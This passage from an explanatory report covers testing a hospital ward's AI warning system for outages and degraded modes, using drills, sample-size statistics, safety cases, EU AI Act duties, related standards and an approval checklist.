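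The test equipment should match what the ward will use. In its guide to the EU AI Act's robustness rules, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, tells developers to validate their systems on hardware with the same memory, processor and speed as the final installation. A local model that scores 40 patients in 20 seconds on a developer's workstation might need several minutes on the ward's small computer, and the longer runs would drain the battery faster.

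The ward can then combine faults that are likely to occur together. One test could cut the mains and the link at the same time, as a storm would. Another could leave the power off until the gateway's battery runs out, then restore it and check the clock, the certificate and each patient's alarm limits. A third could cut the link while both nurses are busy with a simulated emergency, to see whether anyone else responds.

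### Drills with staff

Technical tests can miss the failures that matter most. Each Waymo car that stopped in the San Francisco blackout would probably have passed a test, because the remote assistance broke down, not the car.

In a drill, the ward's screen shows a false outage message and the nurses work from paper. The hospital can measure how long they take to accept the message, whether they can find the sheets and a working torch, which patients they check first, what other work they drop and whether the on-call assistant answers the phone. An unannounced drill gives more realistic results because staff can't prepare for it, for example by replacing the torch batteries. A written procedure alone is weak evidence, because staff may not follow it.

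The AI has to keep running during the drill. A clinician who isn't on the shift watches the real screen in another room, passes on every genuine alert at once and can end the drill with an agreed phrase. A real emergency, a real outage or a staff absence ends it automatically. An extra nurse stands by but steps in only if a patient would otherwise have to wait, since helping with the rounds would make the staffing look better than it is. Staff know a drill will happen that quarter but not when, and the senior nurse on duty can postpone it. The hospital should begin with announced daytime drills on a few beds.

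Hospitals seem to publish few results from such drills, so the ward will mostly have to compare its times with its own plan: all eight high-risk patients within an hour, and a full round within 2.4 hours. Four drills a year are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all four go well, the true rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Drills are still useful because they uncover problems, such as a locked cupboard or an old phone number, that the hospital can fix the next day.

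### How many tests are enough

Automatic functions are easier to test in large numbers. Suppose the hospital wants to show that the switch to the local model fails in fewer than 1% of link failures. If it failed exactly 1% of the time, the chance of *n* independent tests without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 tests without a failure. The number grows about tenfold each time the target becomes ten times stricter.

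| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 82 years |

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the link fails. If the link fails ten times a month, a switch would still fail about once every ten months.

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. The hospital could instead run 473 tests and allow one failure, which supports the same claim and raises the chance of passing to 32%. It has to choose the rule before it starts, because adding tests after a disappointing result weakens the claim. If the supplier changes the software to fix a failure, the hospital has to restart the count.

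The tests also have to be independent and resemble real outages. An automatic relay could finish 299 tests in under two weeks by disconnecting a spare gateway every hour, but all the tests would share the same gateway, battery and spell of weather. Statisticians correct for such similarity by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 groups of ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests count as only about 55 independent tests and rule out only failure rates above roughly 5%. Repeatedly disconnecting the antenna also gives no evidence about how the system handles a slow link.

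### Why rare combinations need an argument

The hospital's list of nine dependencies contains 36 possible pairs of failures and 84 groups of three. Running 299 half-hour tests of each individual failure, pair and group of three would take 2.2 years without a break, and varying the order and timing of the faults would take longer. To show from real events instead that a disaster happens less than once a century on a ward, the hospital would need about 300 years of operation without one. A thousand similar wards could accumulate those years in under four months, but those months might not include the storm season.

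Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests can underestimate how often two parts fail together. If the local model and the checker each fail in 1% of outages, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that makes both fail, they fail together about 11 times as often as multiplication suggests. Testing each part alone would not reveal that shared cause.

An argument about the design has to replace the missing numbers. Engineers call a written argument with evidence for each step a *safety case*. For the ward, its central claim would be that the nurses' response doesn't depend on which parts have failed. If the checker gets no valid test result, it sounds the buzzer and the nurses start their rounds, which need only paper, torches and enough people. The hospital therefore doesn't need to foresee every combination of failures. An inspector can trace the cables and read the contracts to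 confirm that the checker shares no power supply, network or software with the gateway.

A reviewer can then look for the weakest step, which here is probably the checker itself. If it fails just after the evening handover while the telephone network is down, nobody may notice until the next handover. The reviewer could require nurses to read its display every two hours. For a system that acts, a limit enforced at the machine, such as the maximum dose stored in a drug pump, can serve the same purpose as the rounds, although it can't prevent a dose that is too low.

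### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Three articles of the EU AI Act are directly relevant to degraded modes, though none requires the tests above. The articles apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers many safety uses.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button is useful if an AI is giving a patient the wrong dose. It does nothing for a ward whose warning system has already stopped without an alert, so the duty to make anomalies detectable matters more there.

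The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, including faults in their surroundings. It permits but does not require suppliers to use redundancy and backup or fail-safe plans. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation. Such an interruption protects people from a faulty AI but doesn't replace the service it was providing. Article 15 also requires suppliers to declare their system's accuracy, but not separately for each fallback.

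The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Suspending use would cause an AI outage of unknown length, so the hospital also needs staff to cover it.

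None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and electricity supply. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The earlier date would probably apply to the chlorine controller at the invented waterworks, and the later one to the ward's AI.

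A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold by that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can limit Articles 14 and 15 where medical-device law already gives equal protection, but it cannot limit Article 26. It has until August 2027 to specify those limits, so a hospital that buys a system before then should write the protections it wants into the contract.

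Under the amendments, AI that only improves efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a chlorine controller an optimisation tool.

AESIA's guide is more specific than the Act. If a system raises an alert about its own robustness and nobody responds within a safe time, it should be able to shut itself down. Suppliers should provide tools for safe failure and recovery, and users should know the backup plans. On a ward, shutting down is safe only if it also sets off the buzzer and sends nurses on their rounds. The guide's example of redundancy is a system for police stations that runs in several data centres, but this would not help a station that had lost its own connection.

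### No general duty to keep the service running without AI

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system or service. Perez also argues that neither these documents nor existing service-continuity rules require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum level of service during an interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or keep water flowing, with each sector setting its own level.

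The argument about continuity rules is based on three sets of US rules, for health records, the electricity grid and banks. The 40 instruments also do not include laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Rules on hospital staffing or drinking water could therefore require a manual method in practice without mentioning AI. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, do ask industrial sites to have a manual fallback.

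Perez's opening case shows why the gap matters. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. That model had been public for just three days before the withdrawal, so few essential services can have depended on it. But a hospital that relied on such a model could have lost its AI for almost three weeks while it still had power, a network and fresh data. Its tests should include a day on which the supplier's service refuses every request.

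### Standards that are still taking shape

Standards for *functional safety*, the reliability of automatic protective functions, could eventually give approvers more detailed criteria. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, describes risks and methods. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The Simplex design uses the second arrangement.

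The third part of TS 22440, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. If a supplier says its product follows TS 22440, the buyer should ask which part and which draft or edition. The first part is meant to be used alongside existing functional-safety standards, so following it alone wouldn't be enough.

### The approval checklist

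An approver needs evidence for each part of the plan, not just a statement that the part exists. The last column gives invented results for the hospital.

| Item | Evidence to ask for | Hospital's result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Outage log with start and end times, including a storm season | One dry month only |
| Defaults | Written response to every failure on the list, approved by a senior nurse | Complete |
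| Fallback | Detection rate on local patients, using only the data available in an outage | 74 of 100 past cases |
| Old data | Results of the freeze, delay and clock tests | Failed the delay test |
| Silent failure | Proof that each check reports a fault when someone causes one, and a test interval based on the hidden-failure rate | Passed; daily test alert |
| Staffing | Night rota and times from an unannounced drill | No third person at weekends |
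| Skills | Chart-test results and each nurse's record against the practice minimum | 17 of 20 nurses up to date |
| Recovery | Record of a full restart, with alarm limits read from the gateway | Passed |
| Combined failures | Safety case reviewed by someone who didn't design the system | Reviewed; display now read every two hours |
| Contract | Right to test and read logs, and notice before updates or withdrawal | No notice of withdrawal |

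Good results elsewhere shouldn't outweigh any of these grounds for refusal:

- The system can stop working properly without anyone on duty being able to tell.
- The people on the rota can't bring the process to a safe state in time.
- The limits on a system that acts stop applying when the link drops.
- The supplier won't let the buyer cause faults or read the logs.

The hospital's system meets two of the conditions for refusal. In the delay test, the gateway went back to the remote model after an hour and showed a green screen while alerts were running half an hour late. At weekends, two nurses alone would fall behind on the paper rounds. The approver should therefore refuse to let the AI replace any rounds until the supplier has corrected the gateway, the hospital has repeated the tests and a third person is on call every night.

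Refusing the system altogether could also harm patients, because the ward has two nurses for 40 beds with or without the AI. The approver could allow the AI to raise alarms in addition to the nurses' existing rounds, as long as the screen never marks a patient as normal and the hospital doesn't cut those rounds. The approver could also set deadlines for supplying the missing storm data and fixing the lack of notice before withdrawal, and make approval conditional on meeting them. The approval should name the software version, ward and staffing level it covers, and it should lapse if any of them changes.
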